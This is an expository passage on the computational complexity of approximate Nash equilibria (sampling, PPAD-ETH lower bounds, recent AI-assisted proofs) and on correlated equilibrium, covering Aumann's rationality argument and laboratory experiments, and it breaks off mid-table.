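Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when ε shrinks as an inverse power of the number of actions. But for many purposes a fixed ε such as 0.01 is small enough, since few people would change strategy to gain 1% of the payoff range. If every fixed ε had a fast algorithm, there would be little computational reason to let players correlate their actions.

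### Sampling from an equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which both players use few actions. Suppose each player has $n$ actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take any Nash equilibrium $(x, y)$. Draw $k$ actions independently from $x$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the mixed strategy that plays each action with probability equal to its share of the $k$ draws. Define $\hat{y}$ from $y$ in the same way.

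The payoff of a row against $\hat{y}$ is an average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the row's payoff against $y$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the two differ by more than $ε/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-kε^2/2}$. The same bound holds for each column against $\hat{x}$. With $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the probability that any of them is off by more than $ε/2$ is at most $4n\,e^{-kε^2/2}$, which is below 1 when

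$$k > \frac{2}{ε^2} \ln(4n).$$

So at least one draw of this size keeps every payoff within $ε/2$ of its original value. Let $v$ be the row player's payoff in the original equilibrium. Every row in $\hat{x}$ comes from the support of $x$, so it earns $v$ against $y$ and at least $v - ε/2$ against $\hat{y}$. No row earns more than $v$ against $y$, so none earns more than $v + ε/2$ against $\hat{y}$. The row player can therefore gain at most $ε$ by deviating, and the same is true of the column player.

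This gives an algorithm that doesn't require the original equilibrium as input. It tries every pair of lists of $k$ actions and checks whether either player could gain more than ε by deviating. There are $n^{2k}$ pairs, so the search takes time $n^{O(\log n/ε^2)}$.

With 10,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives $k = 2{,}120$. Increasing the number of actions to a million only raises $k$ to 3,041. But even with 10,000 actions, each player has $10^{8480}$ possible lists, which is too many to search. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 212,000 samples, more than the 10,000 actions available, so sampling doesn't guarantee a support smaller than the full action set.

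For fixed ε, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of $\log n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{53}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{3010}$. The problem is therefore unlikely to be PPAD-hard for fixed ε in two-player games, because a polynomial-time reduction from End-of-the-Line would give every problem in PPAD a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Evidence that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm has to come from a stronger assumption about End-of-the-Line than that it has no polynomial-time algorithm itself.

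### Lower bounds from PPAD-ETH

The assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH). It holds that any algorithm for End-of-the-Line needs time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(s)}$, where $s$ is the combined length of the descriptions of the problem's two circuits and the tilde allows for factors of $\log s$ in the exponent. A running time of $2^{s/(\log s)^5}$ would be consistent with PPAD-ETH, but $2^{s^{0.9}}$ would not.

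Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time

$$n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}.$$

The $o(1)$ term tends to zero, so the bound nearly matches the sampling search. The bound holds for some small ε that the theorem does not specify.

Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein earlier obtained much the same bound by assuming a further conjecture, PCP-for-PPAD. It concerns generalized circuits, which are networks of gates like the addition and comparison gadgets in the PPAD-hardness proof, possibly with cycles. Finding values that satisfy every gate to within a small constant error is PPAD-hard. The conjecture, as formulated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that the problem remains PPAD-hard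 even if some constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. It is named after the PCP theorem, which implies that satisfying nearly all the clauses of a satisfiable formula is NP-hard.

*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case in which more than a fifth of the gates may fail. Unless PPAD equals P, the conjecture can therefore hold only if at most a fifth of the gates may fail.

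Hardness that holds even when some players are not nearly satisfied is useful because a two-player game has to represent a game with many players. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) describes the usual method, birthday repetition. The method starts from a game with $m$ players on each of two sides, where everyone has two actions and interacts with at most three players on the other side. Together, the two conjectures imply that finding strategies that leave most of these players nearly satisfied takes time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(m)}$. In the two-player game, each player names a block of $k$ original players from one side and chooses an action for each of them.

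Two random blocks contain about $k^2/m$ interacting pairs, so $k$ must be about $\sqrt{m}$ for the blocks to interact regularly. The new game then has about $N = 2^{\sqrt{m}}$ actions per player, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since $m$ is about $(\log N)^2$, time $2^m$ is about $N^{\log N}$.

If ε shrinks as the game grows, this method gives a lower bound of roughly $N^{\log N/ε}$, whereas the sampling search takes $N^{O(\log N/ε^2)}$. In September 2026 Golowich closed the gap with blocks of unequal size. One player has $t$ large blocks and the other has about $m/t$ small blocks of size $t$, so any two blocks share a constant number of interactions. Large blocks would normally require far too many actions. Golowich instead allows only about $2^t$ patterns of actions per large block, chosen so that mixtures of them can still represent every strategy at a reduced scale. The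 reduction in scale means that ε must be about $t/\sqrt{m}$. With $\log N$ about $t$, this makes $m$ about $(\log N)^2/ε^2$, and the lower bound becomes

$$N^{(\log N/ε^2)^{1-o(1)}}.$$

If both conjectures hold, the sampling search is therefore close to optimal for every shrinking ε that stays well above $1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time, and under these conjectures no algorithm can avoid that growth.

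### What polynomial time can achieve

A 1/2-approximate equilibrium is a weak guarantee, but it is easy to compute. Let $i$ be any row, $j$ a best response to $i$, and $i'$ a best response to $j$. The column player plays $j$, and the row player plays $i$ and $i'$ with probability 1/2 each. Each player is playing a best response at least half the time and can lose at most 1 in the other half, so neither can gain more than 1/2 in expectation by deviating.

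In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the procedure might start from rock, then pick paper, which beats rock, and then scissors, which beats paper. The column player always plays paper, and the row player plays rock half the time and scissors half the time. The row player wins half the time but would always win by playing only scissors, and so has a strong incentive to switch.

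*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the algorithms that have reduced ε for two players. Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393 in 2008, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 in 2023, and Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li reached about 0.3095 in October 2026. For three players, the best guarantee is 1/2, from a 2026 article by Li, Li and Deng on discovering such algorithms with language models. All of these values hold up to an arbitrarily small additive term.

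Even a 0.3095-approximate equilibrium can be very unstable. In Chicken, if both drivers always dare, each earns 0 and could earn 2 by yielding. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that gain is 2/7, or about 0.286, so a pair of strategies that always ends in a crash counts as a 0.3095-approximate equilibrium.

The guarantees get worse with more players. Any algorithm that finds an $α$-approximate equilibrium for some number of players can be turned into one that finds a $1/(2-α)$-approximate equilibrium with one more player. Starting from 1/2 for three players, this gives 2/3 for four and 3/4 for five. These values approach 1, which is a trivial guarantee because every combination of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium.

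Deng and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. Assuming PPAD-ETH, for every constant ε below 1 there is a number of players $C$ for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time. They start from a game $G$ in which finding a δ-approximate equilibrium is hard for some small δ, and construct a game $H$ with $C$ players. Each player of $H$ chooses a combination of actions from $G$ in each of $t$ rounds, as a single sequence. The choices in a round set the frequency of each action of $G$, and each combination's score is the average payoff of its actions against opponents who play independently with those frequencies.

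Every sequence starts with a weight of 1. In each round, a filter lowers the weights of sequences with low-scoring combinations until the total weight is a fixed fraction $q$ of what it was before the round. A player earns 1 if the filter never lowers the weight of their sequence, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff after $t$ rounds is therefore at most $q^t$. If $q$ were 0.9, 44 rounds would bring this bound below 0.01.

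If some round puts most of its weight on combinations with nearly the highest score, then almost every action in use is nearly a best response, and the frequencies form a δ-approximate equilibrium of $G$. Otherwise, every round has enough low-scoring combinations for the filter to cut. A player who chose the highest-scoring combination in every round would then almost certainly earn 1, because one player among many hardly affects the frequencies. Everyone could therefore gain nearly 1 on average by deviating, which is impossible in an ε-approximate equilibrium once $t$ and $C$ are large enough. So any such equilibrium of $H$ yields a δ-approximate equilibrium of $G$.

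The problem can remain hard as ε approaches 1 only if the number of players grows. A polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with ε = $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ players, so at ε = 0.9 the problem can be hard only with more than ten players.

These results apply to games given by complete payoff tables. A game with many players has a short description if each player interacts with only a few others, and for such games hardness for constant ε can be proved without assuming PPAD-ETH. Argyrios Deligkas and three colleagues proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2, even with two actions per player. With two actions, finding a 1/2-approximate equilibrium is trivial, because a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff within 1/2 of the better action's.

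### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. "Quasilinear" means that the reduction from End-of-the-Line enlarges the input by at most logarithmic factors. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains that the original conjecture requires this. This limit matters for lower bounds on running time, because if the reduction squared the input length, a bound of $2^s$ would become only $2^{\sqrt{s}}$ in the new length.

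Golowich's lower bound for two-player games therefore now depends only on PPAD-ETH. Several other PPAD-hardness theorems no longer depend on a conjecture. For instance, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) had used PCP-for-PPAD to show that, in certain markets, it is PPAD-hard to find prices at which every buyer gets a bundle within a constant factor of the best affordable one. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* also used it for one of its main theorems.

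A month later, AI systems refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with three variables or their negations in each clause, in time $2^{o(r)}$, where $r$ is the number of variables and $o(r)$ grows more slowly than $r$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such an algorithm, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI's *The exponential time hypothesis is false*, announced on 26 October, proves a similar result for clauses of any fixed length.

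PPAD-ETH survives because, as Deng and colleagues point out, both algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows. Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT as roughly $\exp(r/\sqrt{\log r})$. The saving is also irrelevant in practice. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

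A larger saving, such as a 3-SAT algorithm that ran in time $2^{r^{0.9}}$, would have refuted PPAD-ETH as well, because a computer can quickly convert an End-of-the-Line input into a 3-SAT formula of nearly the same length. Even so, the case for PPAD-ETH is weaker than it was, because ETH also rested on decades of failed attempts to find a much faster algorithm.

### Equilibria with high payoffs

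So far, the problem has been to find any equilibrium. A game may have several, and someone designing a market or a set of traffic rules would want one with high payoffs. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which the payoffs reach a given level. This problem can be NP-hard because such an equilibrium may not exist.

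Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a reduction from satisfiability. For a formula with $n$ variables, each player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), name a variable, name a clause, or play safe. If both players name literals and these do not contradict each other, both earn $n-1$. Naming a variable earns 0 if the opponent names one of its two literals and $n$ if the opponent names any other literal. Naming a clause earns 0 if the opponent names a literal in it and $n$ if the opponent names any other literal. Playing safe earns $n-1$ unless both players do so, when each earns a tiny amount. Any other action earns 0 against an opponent who plays safe, and all remaining combinations earn $n-4$.

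If some assignment satisfies the formula, both players can choose at random among its $n$ true literals and earn $n-1$ each. This is an equilibrium because naming a variable earns $n$ with probability $(n-1)/n$, which also averages $n-1$, and naming a clause earns no more, since every clause contains at least one true literal. If no assignment satisfies the formula, any attempt to do the same leaves a clause that the opponent can profitably name, and the only equilibrium is for both to play safe. It is therefore NP-hard even to tell whether the best equilibrium has a total payoff of $2(n-1)$ or almost nothing.

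This reduction requires exact equilibria, or at least a very small ε, because naming an unsatisfied clause can gain a player as little as 1 when payoffs are on a scale of about $n$. For a fixed ε, the sampling search still takes quasi-polynomial time, and it can find an ε-approximate equilibrium whose payoffs are within $ε/2$ of those in the best exact equilibrium because sampling preserves payoffs to that accuracy.

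## Correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium (CE) drops the requirement that players randomise independently, so the unknown is the joint distribution of their actions. In the usual description, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution $p$ that everyone knows, then privately recommends to each player their own part of it. Players may ignore their recommendations, and $p$ is a CE if no player gains by doing so while the others follow theirs.

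### Two forms of the definition

A recommendation can be informative. A player who hears $a_i$ may learn something about $a_{-i}$, the actions that the mediator has recommended to the others. Following the advice is optimal if, for every alternative action $b$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

This has to hold for every player $i$ and every recommendation $a_i$ that has positive probability. Multiplying by the probability of $a_i$ turns the conditional probabilities into joint ones:

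$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

The payoffs are known numbers, so these inequalities are linear in $p$.

The other form considers a player's whole plan for responding to recommendations. A swap function $\phi$ maps each recommended action to the action that the player will take instead. The distribution $p$ is a CE if, for every player $i$ and every swap function $\phi$,

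$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}).$$

The two forms are equivalent because the gain from a swap function is the sum of its gains on the separate recommendations. If no single replacement is profitable, no combination of them is. Conversely, if replacing $a_i$ by $b$ is profitable, then so is the swap function that makes only this change. A player with ten actions has ten billion swap functions, but the first form covers them all with 90 inequalities. Coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker because it rules out gains only from swap functions that send every recommendation to the same action.

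The two forms are not equivalent for approximate equilibria. In an ε-CE, with payoffs scaled to [0, 1], no swap function raises a player's expected payoff by more than ε. A stricter version requires that, after any recommendation with positive probability, no alternative action raises the player's conditional expected payoff by more than ε. The stricter version implies the ordinary one because the gain from a swap function is an average of these conditional gains.

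The converse fails when bad advice is rare. Suppose that in Chicken the mediator always tells the column driver to dare, and tells the row driver to yield with probability 0.99 and to dare with probability 0.01. A row driver told to dare will crash by obeying and would gain 2 points by yielding instead, or about 0.286 on the 0-to-1 scale. Averaged over all draws, the gain is below 0.003, and no other deviation is profitable. The distribution is therefore an ε-CE for ε = 0.003, while the strict version needs an ε of about 0.286. For product distributions, the ordinary version is ε-approximate Nash equilibrium and the strict version is ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium.

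### Chicken with a mediator

In the game of Chicken, each driver gets a payoff of 6 if both yield and 0 if both dare and crash. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Aumann's example of a correlated equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to each outcome except the crash.

A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield". Daring gives 7 and yielding would give 6, so the driver obeys. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Yielding gives $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average and daring would give $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$, so this driver obeys too. Each driver's expected payoff is $(6+2+7)/3 = 5$. Each of the two pure Nash equilibria gives an average of 4.5 across the two drivers, and the mixed one gives each driver $14/3 \approx 4.67$, so no mixture of Nash equilibria can average more than $14/3$.

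A mediator can do better still by recommending mutual yielding more often. Let $y$ be its probability, and let $p$ be the probability of each of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver dares. A driver who hears "yield" obeys if $6y + 2p \ge 7y$, or $y \le 2p$. Mutual yielding can therefore be at most as likely as the two one-sided outcomes together. It pays 6 on average and they pay 4.5, so the best symmetric CE puts probability 1/2 on mutual yielding, 1/4 on each one-sided outcome and nothing on the crash:

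| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Dare** | 1/4 | 0 |

Each driver's expected payoff is $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 7 = 5.25$. A driver who hears "dare" still prefers to obey. A driver who hears "yield" believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, so both actions have an expected payoff of 14/3. This driver is indifferent, so any further shift towards mutual yielding would break the equilibrium. Forges and Ray's general formula for the best symmetric CE in games of this type gives the same probabilities.

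Correlation can also leave both drivers worse off. If the crash has probability 1/5 and each one-sided outcome has probability 2/5, a driver who hears "dare" is again indifferent, and one who hears "yield" strictly prefers to obey. This distribution is therefore also a CE, but each driver's expected payoff is only 3.6, which is less than the two drivers' average payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

### Mixtures of Nash equilibria and what lies beyond them

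Every Nash equilibrium is a CE. Its joint distribution is a product distribution, so a recommendation carries no information about the other players' actions, and every action in a player's support is a best response to the others' mixed strategies. Conversely, a CE that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium.

The set of CE is also convex, because any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy the linear inequalities satisfies them too. The half-and-half mixture of Chicken's two pure equilibria is therefore a CE. Convexity also shows that 5.25 is the best average payoff in any CE of Chicken, symmetric or not, because exchanging the drivers' roles in a CE gives another CE with the same total payoff, and averaging the two gives a symmetric CE with the same total.

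Players who see a public signal, such as a traffic light, can produce any mixture of Nash equilibria by using the signal to choose which equilibrium to play. These mixtures are the only possible results, because any randomness left in the players' choices after they see the signal is independent, so their strategies must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game for every value of the signal.

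Correlated equilibria beyond these mixtures require recommendations that are at least partly private. If the mediator in the 5.25 equilibrium announced both recommendations, the drivers would know when both had been told to yield, and each would then prefer to dare. When the recommendations are private, a driver told to yield obeys because the other driver may be about to dare.

In a three-player example from Aumann, two players share information that the third must not have. The first player picks top or bottom, and the second picks left or right. If the third player picks a "middle" option, everyone earns 2 when the first two play (top, left) or (bottom, right), and nothing otherwise. The third player can instead choose one of two gambles, one paying 3 if the others play (top, left) and the other paying 3 if they play (bottom, right). No Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. But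 if the first two players toss a coin out of the third's sight to choose between their two good combinations, each gamble is worth only 1.5 to the third player, who therefore picks the middle option, and all three earn 2. If the third player saw the coin, one of the gambles would pay 3 for certain, and the third player would choose it over the middle option.

Correlation can raise players' payoffs even if a game has only one Nash equilibrium. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) gives an example with two players and four actions each. The only Nash equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 7, while a CE that draws uniformly from six other cells of the payoff matrix gives them 7.5 on average.

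In other games, correlation does not help. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players could average 3 each by letting a coin decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, whereas mutual defection gives each only 1. But each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to follow a recommendation to cooperate. Correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games either, because every CE is a mixture of pairs of optimal strategies.

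Sending each player only a recommended action does not limit the distributions a mediator can achieve in equilibrium. In Aumann's original version of the Chicken example, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The row driver learns only whether it picked A and dares if it did, while the column driver learns only whether it picked C and dares if it did. This produces the uniform draw over three outcomes. Private signals can be more detailed than the actions they lead to. But if an action is optimal after each of several signals, it is also optimal for a player who knows only that one of those signals occurred. Every equilibrium with richer signals therefore gives a distribution that satisfies the CE inequalities.

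### Existence without a fixed-point theorem

Since every Nash equilibrium is a CE, Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has a CE. But that proof relies on Brouwer's theorem, and finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-hard. Hart and Schmeidler give an elementary proof based on linear duality in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, and Nau and McCardle independently found a similar one. In *Correlated Equilibria*, von Stengel presents the argument as an auxiliary zero-sum game, whose two players we call the mediator and the critic.

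The mediator picks a combination of actions $s$ for the original game. The critic picks one original player $i$ and two of that player's actions, $a$ and $b$. This amounts to a complaint that $i$ should play $b$ after hearing $a$. If $s$ does recommend $a$ to player $i$, the critic pays the mediator

$$u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(b, s_{-i}),$$

which may be negative. Otherwise no payment takes place.

A mixed strategy for the mediator is a joint distribution over combinations of actions. Its expected payoff against the complaint $(i, a, b)$ is the left-hand side of the corresponding linear CE inequality, so a CE is a mixed strategy that guarantees the mediator at least zero. By the minimax theorem, which follows from linear programming duality, such a strategy exists if the mediator can earn at least zero against every mixed strategy of the critic when the mediator knows that strategy in advance.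 Proving this condition is much easier than proving directly that a CE exists.

Let $y^i_{ab}$ be the probability that the critic makes the complaint $(i, a, b)$. For each player $i$, these numbers define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are the actions of player $i$. From $a$, the chain moves to $b$ with probability $y^i_{ab}$ and otherwise stays where it is. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, which one step of the chain leaves unchanged. In a stationary distribution $x_i$, as much probability flows out of each action as flows into it:

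$$x_i(a) \sum_b y^i_{ab} = \sum_c x_i(c)\, y^i_{ca}.$$

The mediator draws each player's action independently from that player's stationary distribution. For any fixed actions $s_{-i}$ of the others, the expected payment from complaints about player $i$ is

$$\sum_{a,b} x_i(a)\, y^i_{ab}\,\big[u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(b, s_{-i})\big] = \sum_a u_i(a, s_{-i}) \Big[x_i(a) \sum_b y^i_{ab} - \sum_c x_i(c)\, y^i_{ca}\Big].$$

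Every bracket on the right is zero, so the mediator earns zero whatever the payoffs are. The mediator can therefore always earn at least zero, and a CE exists.

For example, suppose the critic complains with probability 2/3 that the row driver in Chicken should change "yield" to "dare", and with probability 1/3 that the same driver should change "dare" to "yield". The stationary distribution puts probability 1/3 on yielding and 2/3 on daring, so each complaint applies with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The row driver would lose from one change exactly what they would gain from the other, so their expected gain is zero.

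The stationary distribution is a fixed point of a linear map, so one can find it by solving linear equations. The mediator's reply is a product distribution that depends on the critic's strategy. The minimax theorem provides a single joint distribution that works against every strategy of the critic. This distribution is generally correlated; if it were a product distribution, it would be a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler also extend their result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

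### Aumann's argument from rationality

So far, someone has had to send recommendations. Aumann's 1987 article argues that rational players will act out a CE even if nobody does. The argument describes a game by a set of possible states of the world and has three premises:

1. Each state specifies everything that any player may be uncertain about, including the action that every player chooses. Players have private information about the state and know their own action.
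2. In every state, each player's action maximises that player's expected payoff given their information. This makes rationality common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
3. All players have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for the states before they take any private information into account.

The common prior, together with the actions chosen in each state, determines a joint distribution over combinations of actions. By the second premise, whenever a player's information leads them to choose an action $a$, that action is optimal given the information. Averaging over all the information that leads to $a$ shows that $a$ is also optimal for a player who knows only that they are about to choose it. This is the CE inequality, so the distribution is a CE. Conversely, every CE arises in this way from some set of states.

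In this argument, each player picks a definite action without randomizing, and the probabilities describe other people's uncertainty about that action. The players' actions can be correlated without any contact between them. Aumann imagines two people who attended the same business school and a third who does not know what the school teaches. The third person may expect the other two to act alike without being able to guess how.

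#### Probabilities for one's own choice

The first premise can seem to deny that players choose freely, since the state already fixes what they do. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) also objects to the idea that players have beliefs about their own actions. Aumann replies that the states describe the game as an outside observer would see it. Each player needs this description because the other players do not know what that player will choose, and the player has to work out what they expect. When a player's probabilities depend on their own choice, this reflects the information that led to the choice, not an effect of the choice on the other players.

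Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this reply also requires players to hold their beliefs about the others fixed when they consider a different action. Otherwise, they might reason as if choosing to yield could make the other driver yield. The CE inequalities build in this condition by using the same conditional probabilities for the recommended action and the alternative.

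#### Common knowledge of rationality

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that Bayesian decision theory implies nothing about what a player should expect others to do, and that game theorists should turn to psychology for those expectations. Aumann answers that they overlook how a rational player has to consider what others are thinking, including what they think about that player's own reasoning.

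Common knowledge of rationality does rule some actions out, but on its own it rules out much less than a CE does. Nau and McCardle discuss a game in which each of two players has a safe middle action and two risky outer ones:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only CE is (Middle, Centre), but common knowledge of rationality also permits the other four actions. Top is a best response to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left to Top, so a player can justify any of them by continuing around the cycle. Both players can then believe that they will outguess the other, which is impossible under a common prior.

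#### The common prior

Without a common prior, Aumann's theorem yields only a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player has their own probabilities. This is a very weak requirement. Aumann gives a two-player zero-sum game in which the only CE gives the row player 1 and the column player −1, but a subjective correlated equilibrium has both players expecting to win 3.

Aumann defends the common prior by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Nobody can be an expert on what another person should like, but people consult experts about probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking. Aumann sees no rational basis for two people who have always had the same information to assign different probabilities. Differences in belief should therefore come from differences in information.

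Gul replies that the prior makes sense only if the players once held it. On one interpretation, the states only describe what the players believe now, what they believe about one another's beliefs, and so on. The prior stage then never happened, and it is unclear what it means for the players to agree at that stage. On the other interpretation, the prior stage did happen, but Bayesian theory does not require people to start with the same beliefs. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* calls this second interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian".

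As Hédoin recounts, Aumann answered in 1998 that the prior stage may be hypothetical. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they must have a common prior, even if there was never a time before they received their information. Hédoin objects that the first condition is close to the assumption it is supposed to justify. Also, while people can converge on the objective odds of a fair lottery, the right probabilities in a game depend on what the other players will do, which depends on what they believe, so there may be no independent fact to converge on.

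Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restate the assumption entirely in terms of the players' present beliefs, in response to the charge that it is meaningless without a prior stage. In the version published in 1999, the key condition is that players cannot "agree to disagree" about any aspect of their beliefs. This gives the assumption a meaning but leaves open why players should satisfy it.

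A common prior would also be hard to test for. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers players' beliefs, their beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. In models with finitely many states, a common prior restricts these beliefs no more than the much weaker assumption that the players' priors give positive probability to the same states. If players agreed about what was possible, asking them about any finite number of these levels could therefore never show that they lacked a common prior.

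Nau and McCardle start from what players do instead of assuming a common prior. A player who chooses $a$ when $b$ was available shows that they would accept a bet that pays what $a$ earns minus what $b$ would have earned. An outside observer can take the other side of many such bets at once. Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no combination of bets lets the observer win money at that outcome without risking a loss at any other. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some CE gives it positive probability. Players who never let an observer exploit them as a group therefore act as if they had a common prior.

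In the guessing game above, the observer can bet against all four outer actions, winning 3 if both players choose an outer action and 1 if exactly one does. Nobody pays anything at (Middle, Centre). The observer's gains do not come equally from both players. At (Top, Left), for example, the observer collects 12 from the row player and pays 9 to the column player, who has no reason to object. Nau and McCardle's premise is therefore stronger than a requirement that each player avoid being exploited. It replaces the assumption of shared beliefs with an assumption about the group, and a purely self-interested player may reject both.

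Aumann's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the common prior, which is easiest to defend when the players have a shared source for it. Hédoin discusses the economist Herbert Gintis's suggestion that common priors come from a common culture, with social norms acting as a "choreographer" from which people learn what to expect of each other. This would explain why members of one community might play a CE, but it would make their doing so a fact about their society, not a consequence of rationality.

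### Who supplies the correlation?

A mediator is the most direct source of correlation. The mediator doesn't need the power to punish, because obeying is already in each player's interest. But the players must trust the mediator to draw from the announced distribution and keep each recommendation private.

Players can also correlate their actions without a mediator by observing the same event. If everyone sees the whole event, such as a coin toss or a traffic light, the resulting equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria. Other correlated equilibria require players to see different parts of the event, as with the device from which one driver learns about A and the other about C. In games played over time, computer programs can correlate their actions through a common random seed.

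Forges and Ray credit Imre Bárány and Elchanan Ben-Porath with showing that, under suitable assumptions, players can reach any CE outcome without an outside signal by exchanging direct messages before the game. When there are only two players, each sees every message, so ordinary conversation works like a public signal and gives them only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

Cryptography can get round this by letting the two players exchange messages that neither can fully read. Suppose the drivers want the uniform draw over three outcomes. The row driver encrypts the three pairs of recommendations and sends them in a random order. The column driver picks one pair, re-encrypts the row driver's half so that the row driver cannot recognise it, and returns it to be decrypted. To read the other half, the column driver adds a secret random number to it while it is still encrypted, which a suitable encryption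 scheme allows, asks the row driver to decrypt the sum, and subtracts the number. Each driver learns only their own recommendation, provided that both follow the protocol and neither has the computing power to break the encryption.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested a CE in the laboratory. In their version of Chicken, each player earned 39 if both yielded and 3 if both dared. If only one dared, that player earned 48 and the other earned 9. Players received private recommendations drawn from a CE with probability 0.25 on mutual yielding and 0.375 on each outcome where only one player dared. If both players followed their recommendations, each would earn about 31.1 on average, compared with 21 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 28.5 from alternating between the pure ones.

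In the baseline treatment, players followed roughly 80% of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow certain ones. They earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff but less than they would have with full obedience. Cason and Sharma then paired people with robots that always obeyed, and people played the CE. They still did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern about the other player's payoff did not explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma attribute it to players' uncertainty about what their human opponents believed and would do, a kind of doubt that Aumann's premises exclude.

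The CE in that experiment also offered higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria, so people may have obeyed because the advice looked profitable. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, separated the two explanations. In their game, both players got 7 if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The 192 participants, in 16 sessions of 12, each played 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in half of the rounds. Each session used one of four distributions of recommendations. The experimenters announced the distribution publicly and told participants that following the advice was optional.

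| Distribution | Both yield | One dares | Both dare | CE? | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Expected match if ignored | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
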